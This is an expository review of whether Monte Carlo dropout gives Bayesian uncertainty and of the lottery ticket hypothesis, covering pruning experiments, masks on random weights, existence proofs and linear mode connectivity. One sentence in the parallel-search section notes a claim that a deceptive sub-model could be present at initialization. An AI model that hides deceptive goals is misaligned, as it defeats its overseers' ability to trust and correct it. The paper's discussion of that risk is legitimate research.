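Only the first half depends on $w$. Averaged over the targets, it is smallest when $2w = 2$, so training settles at $w = 1$. The sampled predictions are 0 and 2, equally often, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. These values are the same for 10 examples as for 10,000. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior for the target mean has a variance of $1/N$, which is 0.1 for 10 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000.

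Adding the weight decay that the variational argument prescribes doesn't make the variance of the predictions fall with more data. With $l = 1$, the kept weight is $2N/(N+1)$ after doubling, and the variance rises from 0.83 at $N = 10$ examples to 1.00 at $N = 10{,}000$. The prior shrinks the weight less when there are more data, so the two possible predictions are further apart.

A single weight is an extreme case, because dropping it removes the entire network. If the output is instead the sum of 100 such weights, each with its own mask, training without weight decay gives a mean of 1.98 and a variance of 0.039. This is much closer to a sensible answer, but the variance still doesn't depend on the number of examples. It matches the Bayesian variance at about 25 examples, so the network is overconfident with fewer examples and too uncertain with more.

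Gal and Ghahramani's own reinforcement-learning experiment may show the same effect. They trained an agent to move around a simulated world, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. It chose each action with one random pass, a version of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent with a standard exploration method took 175. But after about 1,000 batches it seemed to stop improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still sampling random moves. If the posterior had narrowed, those moves would have become rarer.

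The usual reply is to learn the keep probability $p$ from the data. Gal does this in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis. The KL term in the objective contains the entropy of the masks, $H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, multiplied by the number of units in the layer. In standard dropout $p$ is fixed, so the entropy is constant and can be ignored. When $p$ is learned, the entropy pulls it towards 1/2, but this pull matters less as the number of examples grows. For linear regression, Gal proves that the best keep probability tends to 1 as the amount of data goes to infinity, so the spread of the dropout samples vanishes.

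Gradient descent can't adjust $p$ through masks of zeros and ones, because the masks don't change smoothly with $p$. Concrete dropout therefore draws mask entries from a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, with most of its probability near the two ends. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation as data accumulate, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast the spread converges or how far it is from the exact answer.

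In the one-weight network, the discrepancy is enormous. Without weight decay, the best kept value is 2 for any keep probability, and the objective (multiplied by two, as a function of $p$) is

$$\text{constant} - 4Np - 2H(p)$$

Its minimum is at $p/(1-p) = e^{2N}$. With ten examples, the odds of keeping the weight are about 485 million to 1, and the variance of the predictions is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with the Bayesian value of 0.1. The spread now shrinks far too quickly because the mask distribution can only divide its probability between 0 and one other value. Ten examples rule out 0, and the distribution cannot represent uncertainty between, say, 1.8 and 2.2. Large networks have many more possible outputs, and the entropy term grows with the number of units, so their spread should not shrink this fast.

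Gal also found that the variational objective doesn't always reliably indicate the best keep probability. In networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the objective and the held-out log-likelihood largely agreed on the best value when he assumed little noise in the data ($\tau = 50$). When he assumed more noise ($\tau = 10$), dropping half the units gave a better objective than dropping none, but a worse held-out log-likelihood. He suggests that the objective may be too loose a bound in some settings. The two measures were correlated again when he used a thousand times as much data.

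### Infinite divergences and improper priors

The argument for weight decay has a technical problem. Under dropout, a weight is exactly zero with positive probability, but a normal prior assigns zero probability to any single value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite whatever the weights are, so strictly speaking no member of the family is closer to the posterior than any other.

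Gal and Ghahramani avoid this in their appendix by replacing each exact value with a very narrow normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. For wide layers and small $\sigma$, the divergence is then approximately the weight-decay term plus a constant that contains $-\log \sigma^2$. This constant goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero, but it doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect their gradients. They suggest a $\sigma$ of around $10^{-33}$, small enough for a computer to treat the noise as zero.

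The repair is good enough for training the weights, but it makes the value of the objective nearly meaningless. For example, *Deep Insights* notes that if we also use the objective to choose the prior's scale $l$, a small enough $\sigma$ makes the best $l$ so large that the data no longer affect the model. Gal's solution is a discrete prior over the numbers that a computer can represent. Both distributions then put probability on exact values, so the divergence is finite, and its gradients are the same as before. I think this is an adequate reply for ordinary dropout, since it makes the objective well defined without changing the algorithm.

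The related method of variational Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each weight by random normal noise instead of a zero or a one, has a more serious defect. Its usual justification needs a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, and the area under this curve is infinite near $w = 0$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood normally leaves the area infinite, because the data still have positive probability when one weight is zero. The method then has no posterior to approximate.

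### What a distribution over masks cannot express

Even with a well-defined objective, the best approximation in a family of distributions may match the posterior poorly. For example, a model trained on two well-separated clusters of data should be confident at both and less certain between them. *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2019) shows that a shallow network with MC dropout can't do this.

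The reason is easiest to see with one input, one hidden layer of rectified linear units, and masks on the hidden units only. If unit $j$ has input weight $a_j$, constant $b_j$ and output weight $v_j$, the variance of the output across masks is

$$\text{Var}(x) = p(1-p) \sum_j v_j^2 \max(0,\, a_j x + b_j)^2$$

Every term in the sum is a convex function of $x$, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, whatever the weights are.

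The restriction does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. A unit in the second layer can be active in the gap between the clusters and nowhere else, so dropping it adds variance only there. But the training data contain no examples from the gap, and whether training produces such units is an empirical question.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticise the method more broadly, prompted by its popularity in medical imaging, and conclude that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". Their example is a linear model with ten weights, for which they can compute the exact posterior. Dropout gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings of these weights, and none matches the setting that generated the data, so the mask distribution gives the true model a probability of zero. The divergence from the exact posterior to the mask distribution is therefore infinite.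 For the normal distributions they fitted instead, the divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

The infinite divergence is less damaging than it sounds, because any finite collection of models has it, even a thousand samples from the exact posterior, which would give excellent predictions. The objection about where the 1,024 settings lie is more serious. Once training has fixed the full list of weights, every other setting is the same list with some weights replaced by zeros. The exact posterior in the example has a single peak, but dropout still produces 1,024 separate points, whose positions are unrelated to how uncertain each weight is given the data.

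### A comparison with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the method on problems simple enough to compare it with more exact Bayesian methods. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but no training inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2.

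The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 rectified linear units and a drop rate of 15%, so the convexity argument does not apply to it. Djupskås and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior by a Markov chain method. They compared each method's mean prediction and 95% interval with the true function.

All three methods fitted the function better as the amount of data increased. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. More noise made the dropout intervals wider where there were data, but still no wider in the gap. The pattern was the same in a two-dimensional problem with a hole in the training data, where the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but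 its variance didn't rise.

Gal and Ghahramani, by contrast, found that the spread grew far from the data when they extrapolated atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements with larger rectified linear networks. This may be because the spread depends on the size of the input rather than its distance from the data. In a rectified linear network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output of every subnetwork, and so doubles the standard deviation, wherever the training examples lie. Uncertainty would then grow in a distant extrapolation but not in a gap around zero, which is where Djupskås and colleagues placed their gap. Gal and Ghahramani warn in their appendix that the uncertainty can increase with the magnitude of the data and that it isn't calibrated.

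The dropout network's error also varied with the random seed. Over 100 seeds, its mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different seeds, the intervals did widen in the gap, and they resembled the Bayesian intervals even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout. In this experiment, the useful disagreement came from separate training runs, not from the dropout masks.

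The experiments used small networks on artificial problems and compared the intervals mainly through plots. The Bayesian network also used a different nonlinear function from the dropout network. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would require further experiments. But their results count against treating the spread of its predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without checking it on the problem at hand.

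### Do masks get weight according to the evidence?

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another way to describe MC dropout, which bears directly on the evidence test. In their description, every weight has a switch that is on with prior probability $p$. A Bayesian would use the data to update beliefs about both the weights and the switches. MC dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior.

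In standard dropout, training changes what the subnetworks compute but not the probability of each mask. In the one-weight network, ten examples with a mean of 2 are about 485 million times as likely under the subnetwork that outputs 2 as under the one that outputs 0, but dropout still gives each subnetwork a probability of one half.

Learning the keep probability changes this in the one-weight case. The learned odds are $e^{2N}$, the same odds that Bayes' rule gives for the two outputs if they start out equally likely, so the average consists almost entirely of one sub-model. In a wider layer, however, all the units normally share one keep probability, so two masks that keep the same number of units have equal weight even if one subnetwork fits the data much better.

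In *Deep Insights*, Gal derives a closer match to Bayesian weighting from a "spike and slab" prior, which gives each group of weights some chance of being exactly zero. The probability of dropping a group then depends on the data through the size of its weights, but he found the method too numerically unstable to implement easily. The method also treats the groups as independent. If two units were useful only as a pair, the evidence would favour masks that keep both or drop both, and independent keep probabilities cannot represent that dependence.

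## The view that training selects a subnetwork already present

Standard dropout gives a subnetwork no extra weight for fitting the data well. The lottery ticket view holds that ordinary training does favour some subnetworks over others, without applying any masks. In this view, a few of a large network's subnetworks happen to start with random weights from which learning goes well, and gradient descent strengthens those few. The trained network is therefore not an average in which all subnetworks count equally. This view also covers networks trained without dropout, including most large language models.

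### Finding a winning ticket

The view began with pruning, the practice of deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Engineers could often delete 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, but when they trained the resulting small network from scratch, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the small networks needed their original starting weights. Their procedure has five steps:

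1. Give a network random weights $w_0$ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights closest to zero, for example the smallest fifth in each layer. The survivors define a mask $m$ on the weights.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values, which gives the subnetwork $m \odot w_0$.
5. Train this subnetwork, then repeat from step 3.

If the subnetwork trains to the full network's accuracy in no more steps than the full network needed, it is a winning ticket.

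Their smallest example was a network with 266,000 weights that classified the MNIST digits. After about seven rounds, 21% of the weights remained, and the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network had. Accuracy peaked when 13.5% of the weights remained, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% remained, or about 9,600 weights. Frankle and Carbin also pruned three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, using the small CIFAR-10 images. The best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

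"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports a control that kept each ticket's mask but drew fresh random weights. At 21% of the original size, the MNIST ticket was half a percentage point more accurate than the same subnetwork with fresh weights, and it reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast. The networks with fresh weights began to lose accuracy at this size, whereas the tickets kept theirs down to 2.9%. So the pattern of connections doesn't explain the result by itself. In VGG-19, a network with 20 million weights, the original starting values mattered only after about 80% of the weights were gone.

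Frankle and Carbin found that the ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights, so the ticket does not start out nearly trained. The subnetwork present at the start learns well, but it may still fail the competence test until it has been trained.

They also repeated the experiment with dropout, since one of the subnetworks that dropout trains might be a winning ticket. Randomly dropping half the units during training raised the three convolutional networks' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Pruning then raised it further, by a maximum of 2.3 to 4.7 points depending on the network, so training many random subnetworks evidently didn't make them all equally good.

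For deeper networks, the procedure worked only when the learning rate was lower than usual or rose gradually at the start of training. Later researchers mostly use rewinding, which resets the weights to their values from slightly after the start. In his later thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle therefore claims only that tickets exist "from an early point in training".

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

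Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss after $j$ steps, with test accuracy $a$. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that there exists a mask $m$ that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, such that the subnetwork starting from $m \odot w_0$ reaches accuracy $a' \geq a$ after $j' \leq j$ steps. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that experiments and theory strongly indicate that the hypothesis holds broadly, but also quotes Frankle as no longer thinking that people should work on lottery tickets.

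Frankle and Carbin also proposed, as an "untested conjecture", that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork when it trains the full network. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a larger network contains more possible subnetworks. *It's not a lottery, it's a race* (2026) uses "hypothesis" for the claim that these subnetworks exist and "conjecture" for the claim that gradient descent selects them. Many other writers use "lottery ticket hypothesis" for both.

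The pruning experiment supports the hypothesis but provides little evidence about the conjecture. It shows how a subnetwork behaves when trained alone, but the same weights can change differently when the full network is trained. In the earlier example of a logistic unit with weights of 2 and −1, the gradient for the first weight was −0.119 when the mask kept only the first input. In the full unit, the prediction is 0.731 instead of 0.881, and that gradient is −0.269. The weight moves more than twice as far in one step because the error now depends on the second input too.

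### Masks that work without training

If gradient descent only had to select a subnetwork, some subnetworks might perform well before any training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, looked for such subnetworks by applying masks from pruned networks to the untrained weights. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. With a mask that kept the weights that ended up largest, it got nearly 40% right. Also removing the weights that changed sign during training raised this to about 80%. Replacing every surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised it to 86%.

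They then trained the mask itself. Each weight stayed frozen at its random value, and gradient descent adjusted the probability of keeping it. Dropout does the reverse, fixing the keep probability and training the weights. The table gives test accuracies for weights that differ only in sign. With the trained masks, they also rescaled the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones.

| Network and task | Mask taken from a trained network | Trained mask | Trained weights |
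|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet. They gave every weight a score and kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. For the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, with weight $w_{uv}$, the score changes at each step by

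$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, Z_u\, w_{uv}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $Z_u$ is the output of unit $u$ and $I_v$ is the total input to unit $v$. The score rises if the connection pushes $I_v$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Deleted connections are scored too, so they can return.

In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, this method found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%, about five points more than the best subnetwork found.

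Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found similar subnetworks for translation. They built each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, by applying a different mask to the same random weight matrix. With a fixed, pretrained embedding layer (which turns words into lists of numbers), the masked network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

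Ramanujan and colleagues give a rough numerical argument for why such subnetworks should exist. If a random subnetwork has a tiny chance $q$ of being good enough, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks is good enough is $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a million and $S$ is ten million, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, but they share weights, so a proof needs a different argument.

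### Proofs that the subnetworks exist

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof, for networks of rectified linear units, that an untrained network can contain a subnetwork that approximates a given target network. If the target has depth $l$ and its weights are not too large, a wide enough random network of depth $2l$ very probably contains a subnetwork whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the target's for every input of length at most one.

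The construction copies the target one weight at a time. Each connection in the target becomes a path through two layers of the random network, and the product of the two random weights along the path acts as a single weight. With enough random paths, some product will be close to the desired value, and the mask deletes the others. The random network must be very wide. To approximate a target of width $d$ and depth $l$ to within error $\epsilon$, the construction needs a width that grows as $d^5 l^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

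Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, greatly reduced the width by adding several random weights together instead of looking for one that fits. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random weights are

$$0.81, \quad -0.52, \quad 0.29, \quad 0.08, \quad -0.44$$

The closest single weight to the target of 0.37 is 0.29, but keeping the first and last weights gives $0.81 - 0.44 = 0.37$ exactly. Five weights have 32 subsets, and each additional weight doubles the count, so the best achievable error shrinks exponentially. Finding a single weight within 0.01 of a target takes far more draws. A sample of 100 random draws between −1 and 1 includes one that close only 63% of the time.

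With sums, a width proportional to

$$d \log \frac{d\,l}{\min(\epsilon, \delta)}$$

is enough, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Pensia and colleagues also prove that, for networks of two layers, no method of pruning can manage with much less. To test the idea, they rebuilt a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights, choosing a subset of about 21 random numbers for each weight. The copy had the same test accuracy as the original, 97.19%. Choosing the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

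*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to attention, the part of a transformer that compares words with one another. Attention multiplies two weight matrices, so the same method can approximate their product by pruning two random matrices. The extension covers whole transformers only if they have no normalisation layers, and modern language models generally have them.

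All these proofs involve deleting individual weights, whereas standard dropout deletes whole units. Malach and colleagues show that deleting units from a random network with one hidden layer is much weaker than deleting weights, and can achieve no more than leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. The existence proofs therefore give no reason to expect the subnetworks that dropout samples before training to include good ones.

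### Why the mask does the work

In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, an untrained network's accuracy at classifying images fell to chance as the share of weights kept by the mask approached 100%. The full random network therefore can't already classify images, and the mask does more than uncover an existing ability. In the full network, a unit in the good subnetwork also receives signals from many units outside it, and its output becomes informative only when the mask removes those signals.

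The existence theorem is also too general to show that the random network contains information about a particular task. Pensia and colleagues' result holds for every target of a given size at once, so a random network that contains a good digit classifier also contains one whose scores are all reversed. For example, keeping 0.08 and −0.44 from the five random weights above gives −0.36, almost the opposite of 0.37. Nothing in the weights favours one over the other, so the choice has to be made when picking the mask.

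Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. Specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 7 bits. A mask on 21 random weights contains 21 bits, which is more than enough to encode the trained weight. In the MNIST reconstruction, Pensia and colleagues started from an already trained network and encoded its weights as subsets of random weights.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an even simpler example of a network with several connections between every pair of units, whose weights are spaced by powers of two. By choosing which connections to keep, we can give each pair any total weight we like, and so build any network with the same number of units, though it would be odd to say that the initial network contained anything useful.

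Experiments led Zhou and colleagues to a similar view, which they summarise as "masking is training". When they froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero, the subnetworks usually trained worse. They think this is because most of those weights had been moving toward zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test this, they set to zero only the deleted weights that had shrunk and left the others at their initial values. These subnetworks did as well as the original tickets after light pruning, and better after heavy pruning.

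Choosing a mask doesn't avoid the difficulty of training either. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible set of data. In practice, Frankle and Carbin had to train a network 15 or more times to find their tickets, pruning it further after each round. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still calls the rewinding method computationally prohibitive, and proposes a search for a mask near the start of training that needs less computation. That search is also an optimisation guided by data. The existence results therefore show that selecting connections is about as powerful as adjusting weights, but they don't show that ordinary training works by selection.

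### Training as a search over many hypotheses at once

People on AI alignment forums such as LessWrong often discuss a stronger version of the conjecture. LessWrong's topic page *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes networks as getting most of their performance from subnetworks that are present at initialisation and already "approximate the final policy". Training then increases the weight on those subnetworks and reduces the weight on the rest, which would otherwise interfere. On this reading, a network is a collection of hypotheses that gradient descent searches in parallel.

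The view that training selects a subnetwork already present goes beyond Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, which requires only that the tickets are easy to train. Like Bayesian updating, this view requires every hypothesis to be present from the start. If it is right, an unwanted sub-model could also be present at initialization, as some writers have argued about deceptive ones.

Supporters of the parallel-search reading make three main arguments, the first of which is about efficiency. Testing candidate programs one by one is too slow, but subnetworks share weights, so a single gradient step changes an enormous number of them together. This could explain why simple gradient descent finds good solutions in such large spaces. However, the gradient comes from the full network's error, so it doesn't score each subnetwork separately. A subnetwork that would be right on its own can still have its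 weights changed because the full network is wrong.

The second argument concerns mechanisms with several parts, each useful only if the others exist. In language models, for example, two attention heads can work together to continue a repeated phrase. One head marks each word with the word before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. Neither head reduces the loss alone, so it is unclear how gradient descent could build them one after the other. But if the random network already contains a head that weakly attends to earlier words, the second head becomes slightly useful, and improving the first then reduces the loss. This explanation requires only a crude beginning of the mechanism, not a finished subnetwork.

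The third argument is that larger networks perform better because they hold more tickets. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark studied networks that learned the function $y = x^2$. An earlier theory predicted that the squared error would fall as $N^{-4}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, but they found that it fell as $N^{-1}$. Their explanation is that wider networks contain more tickets on average and combine the tickets' outputs. Averaging $k$ independent estimates divides the variance of their error by $k$, which would give the observed rate if the number of tickets grew in proportion to $N$. In this account many winning tickets contribute to the output, as in the averaging view, but the evidence comes from a problem with a single input.

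In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) present some of the most direct evidence of selection. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, for which they knew what pattern of weights should represent each clause. The networks first mix their inputs, and by undoing that mixing they could see how close each unit was to representing each clause, even before training. Some patterns that started close to the right form became exact. Others that started close disappeared, more often in units that were already representing several clauses, which looks like competition among candidates.

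In one run of the same experiments, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Keeping only the largest 25% of its weights, at their trained values, reduced this to 0.725. Resetting those weights to their initial values gave 0.856, and training them again gave 0.963. Removing the other weights had by itself created many correct patterns in the untrained network. After retraining, a clause often ended up in a different unit, so the ticket preserved a set of workable starting positions rather than a particular circuit. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

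Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed* that noisy gradient descent can't learn a logical function in a reasonable time if the untrained network has no noticeable correlation with it. This supports the idea that something must be present from the start, but a faint correlation is much less than a subnetwork that already approximates the function.

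### Wentworth's version: tickets as small changes to the whole network

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a revision that keeps the idea of selection but drops the claim that training selects a subnetwork. He doubts that an untrained network contains anything like a functioning dog detector. Simple features such as edge detectors may well arise by chance, but the number of possible functions grows far faster than the size of any network. Even with ten inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are $2^{1024}$ possible yes-or-no functions, about $10^{308}$. Dog detection is surely less arbitrary than most functions, but he thinks this advantage is far too small to make up for the number of possibilities.

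The existence proofs don't resolve this doubt, because the subnetworks they describe detect dogs only after a mask has disconnected them from the rest of the network. In the intact network, their units' outputs would have no significant correlation with dogs, so gradient descent would have no signal for strengthening them. Some readers objected that requiring a single unit to detect dogs is too strict, because gradient descent could easily find a weighted sum of many units that correlated with dogs, if one existed. Wentworth agreed that the right condition lies somewhere between one ready-made unit and an arbitrary mask, and he tried to specify it in his revision.

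It starts from research on very wide networks, whose individual weights barely change during training. If the total change $\Delta w$ is small, a linear approximation describes the trained network:

$$f(x; w_0 + \Delta w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \Delta w \cdot \nabla_w f(x; w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$ measures how the output for input $x$ responds to a slight change in each weight of the initial network. The random initialization fixes this gradient for every input, so each choice of $\Delta w$ gives one function of $x$. Wentworth calls the set of these functions the parameter tangent space, and the functions are his lottery tickets. Training picks a ticket that fits the data by approximately solving one linear equation for each training example. A large network has more weights than examples, so many tickets fit perfectly, and he suggests that gradient descent chooses among them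 more or less at random.

A network with one hidden unit illustrates the linear approximation. Let $f(x) = v \max(0, ax)$, starting from $a = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, so that $f(x) = 0.5x$ for positive inputs. If both weights rise by 0.2, the linear formula gives $(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2)x = 0.8x$, while the true output is $0.7 \times 1.2\,x = 0.84x$. The error of $0.04x$ comes from the product of the two weight changes. If a thousand units shared the change in output, each weight would need to change only about a thousandth as much. Each product would be about a millionth as large, and a thousand of them would add up to at most $0.00004x$, so the approximation can be good in a wide network.

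In this version, a ticket is a change to all the weights, so no mask can isolate it. Because the formula is linear in $\Delta w$, the average of two tickets' outputs is the output of a third ticket, whose weight changes are the average of theirs. Any trained network in the tangent space is therefore an average of others in infinitely many ways, and it passes the output test trivially. The set of available functions is still fixed at the start, and training still selects one of them.

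The main objection is that many networks don't train linearly. Forum critics pointed out that the linear approximation performs substantially worse than normal training even for simple fully connected networks, and doubted that it applies to recent language models. If the gradients $\nabla_w f$ change substantially during training, new functions become available, and the network can build features that no small change to the initial network would have produced. One commenter suggested testing a given network by finding the best solution in its tangent space, which is a linear problem for squared error, and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. If the two differ greatly, the tangent space can't be the set of tickets from which training selects. Wentworth's objection to ready-made detectors applies to the subnetwork version of the conjecture whether or not the linear approximation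 holds.

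## The view that a network is one function with inseparable parts

Even in Wentworth's version, training selects from options fixed at the start. Supporters of the one-function view reject selection altogether and argue that gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error, so what one part of a network learns depends on what the other parts are computing at the time. They accept that winning tickets exist, but deny that a large network learns by finding one.

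### Tickets that appear only after training has begun

If training picks out a subnetwork that happened to start with good random weights, that subnetwork should also train well alone from the same weights, and in small networks it does. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the ticket experiment on larger image classifiers, resetting the surviving weights to their values at step 0. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The last column is for Frankle and Carbin's control with fresh random weights.

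| Network and data | Full network | Ticket from step 0 | Same mask, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16 with warm-up, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The original starting weights were no better than new random ones in the standard VGG-16, and barely better on ImageNet. Warm-up, here a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first half of training, recovered the ticket in VGG-16. In a small ResNet, a lower learning rate gave a ticket that matched the full network, but it also reduced the full network's accuracy from 91.7% to 88.8%.

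Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) had already found a remedy, called rewinding, in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They saved the full network's weights $W_k$ after $k$ steps, finished training, pruned the network, and reset the surviving weights to their saved values. Rewinding to step 100 was enough for one VGG network, and rewinding to step 500 was enough for a small ResNet. On ImageNet, they deleted 70% of ResNet-50's weights and rewound the rest to their values 4.4% of the way through training, and the pruned network still trained to full accuracy. Their revised lottery ticket hypothesis is that if the full network needs $T^*$ steps, there is a step $k$ much smaller than $T^*$ and a sparse mask $m$ such that $m \odot W_k$ reaches at least the same accuracy in the remaining $T^* - k$ steps.

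This is a substantial change, because $W_k$ is no longer random. In ResNet-50, 4.4% of training is about four passes over the training set, during which every weight influenced how every other weight changed. The ticket's starting weights therefore depend partly on weights that the mask later deletes.

### Linear mode connectivity

To find out what changes in those early steps, Frankle and colleagues took a network at step $k$, made two copies and trained both to the end. The copies saw the training examples in different random orders and, in many cases, with different random distortions of the images. The researchers then measured the error $E$ at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

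$$W_\alpha = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2, \qquad \text{barrier} = \max_{\alpha} E(W_\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

If the error stays low all along the line, the copies are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues call the network stable from step $k$ onwards if the barrier is below two percentage points.

Two copies can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them. Suppose a network with two rectified linear units learns $|x|$, which equals $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. One copy ends up with input weights 1 and −1, and the other with −1 and 1, so both compute $|x|$ exactly. Halfway between them, both input weights are 0, and the network outputs 0 for every input. The test therefore shows whether training has settled on a region of weights, which is stricter than settling on a function.

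Only LeNet, the smallest network, was stable from step 0. When the others were copied at step 0, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. VGG-16 became stable 1.5% of the way through training, a small ResNet at 3%, Inception-v3 at 16% and ResNet-50 at 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run from step $k$, and found the same barriers.

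They then applied the test to the tickets themselves. A sparse ticket matched the full network only if it was stable, meaning that it ended in the same region whatever the order of the examples. This explains why tickets from step 0 work for LeNet and fail for the larger networks. It also counts against the idea that the random starting weights already contain the winning ticket, because in the larger networks the order of the examples still had a large effect on the final weights.

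A supporter of the selection view can answer that failing to find a ticket at step 0 doesn't prove there is none, since iterative pruning is only one way to search for tickets. The timing also leaves some room for selection, because tickets exist in ResNet-50 after 4.4% of training, well before the full network becomes stable at 20%. Training might first shape some promising parts and then select among them. But those parts would then be products of joint training, whereas under the conjecture they arise by chance.

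In the paper on rewinding, Frankle and colleagues measured how much a ticket depends on the rest of the network. They trained the same subnetwork alone and inside the full network, with the examples in the same order, and measured the distance between its final weights in the two runs. For LeNet's winning ticket the distance was 48, compared with 21 between two runs of the ticket alone with different data orders. Removing the rest of the network therefore changed the ticket's final weights more than twice as much as reshuffling the data did. The same was true in two other setups with winning tickets, and in a fourth the ratio was about 1.4. For a random subnetwork of LeNet the distance was 76, so a ticket depends less on the rest of the network than a random subnetwork does, but it is far from independent of it.

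### When extra neurons make a ticket fail

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, make the most direct case against using lottery tickets to explain why large networks train well. They accept the original pruning results but dispute the lottery analogy, which they break into three claims: that containing a winning ticket is sufficient for a network to succeed, that tickets win or lose independently, and that the chance of success grows with the number of possible subnetworks.

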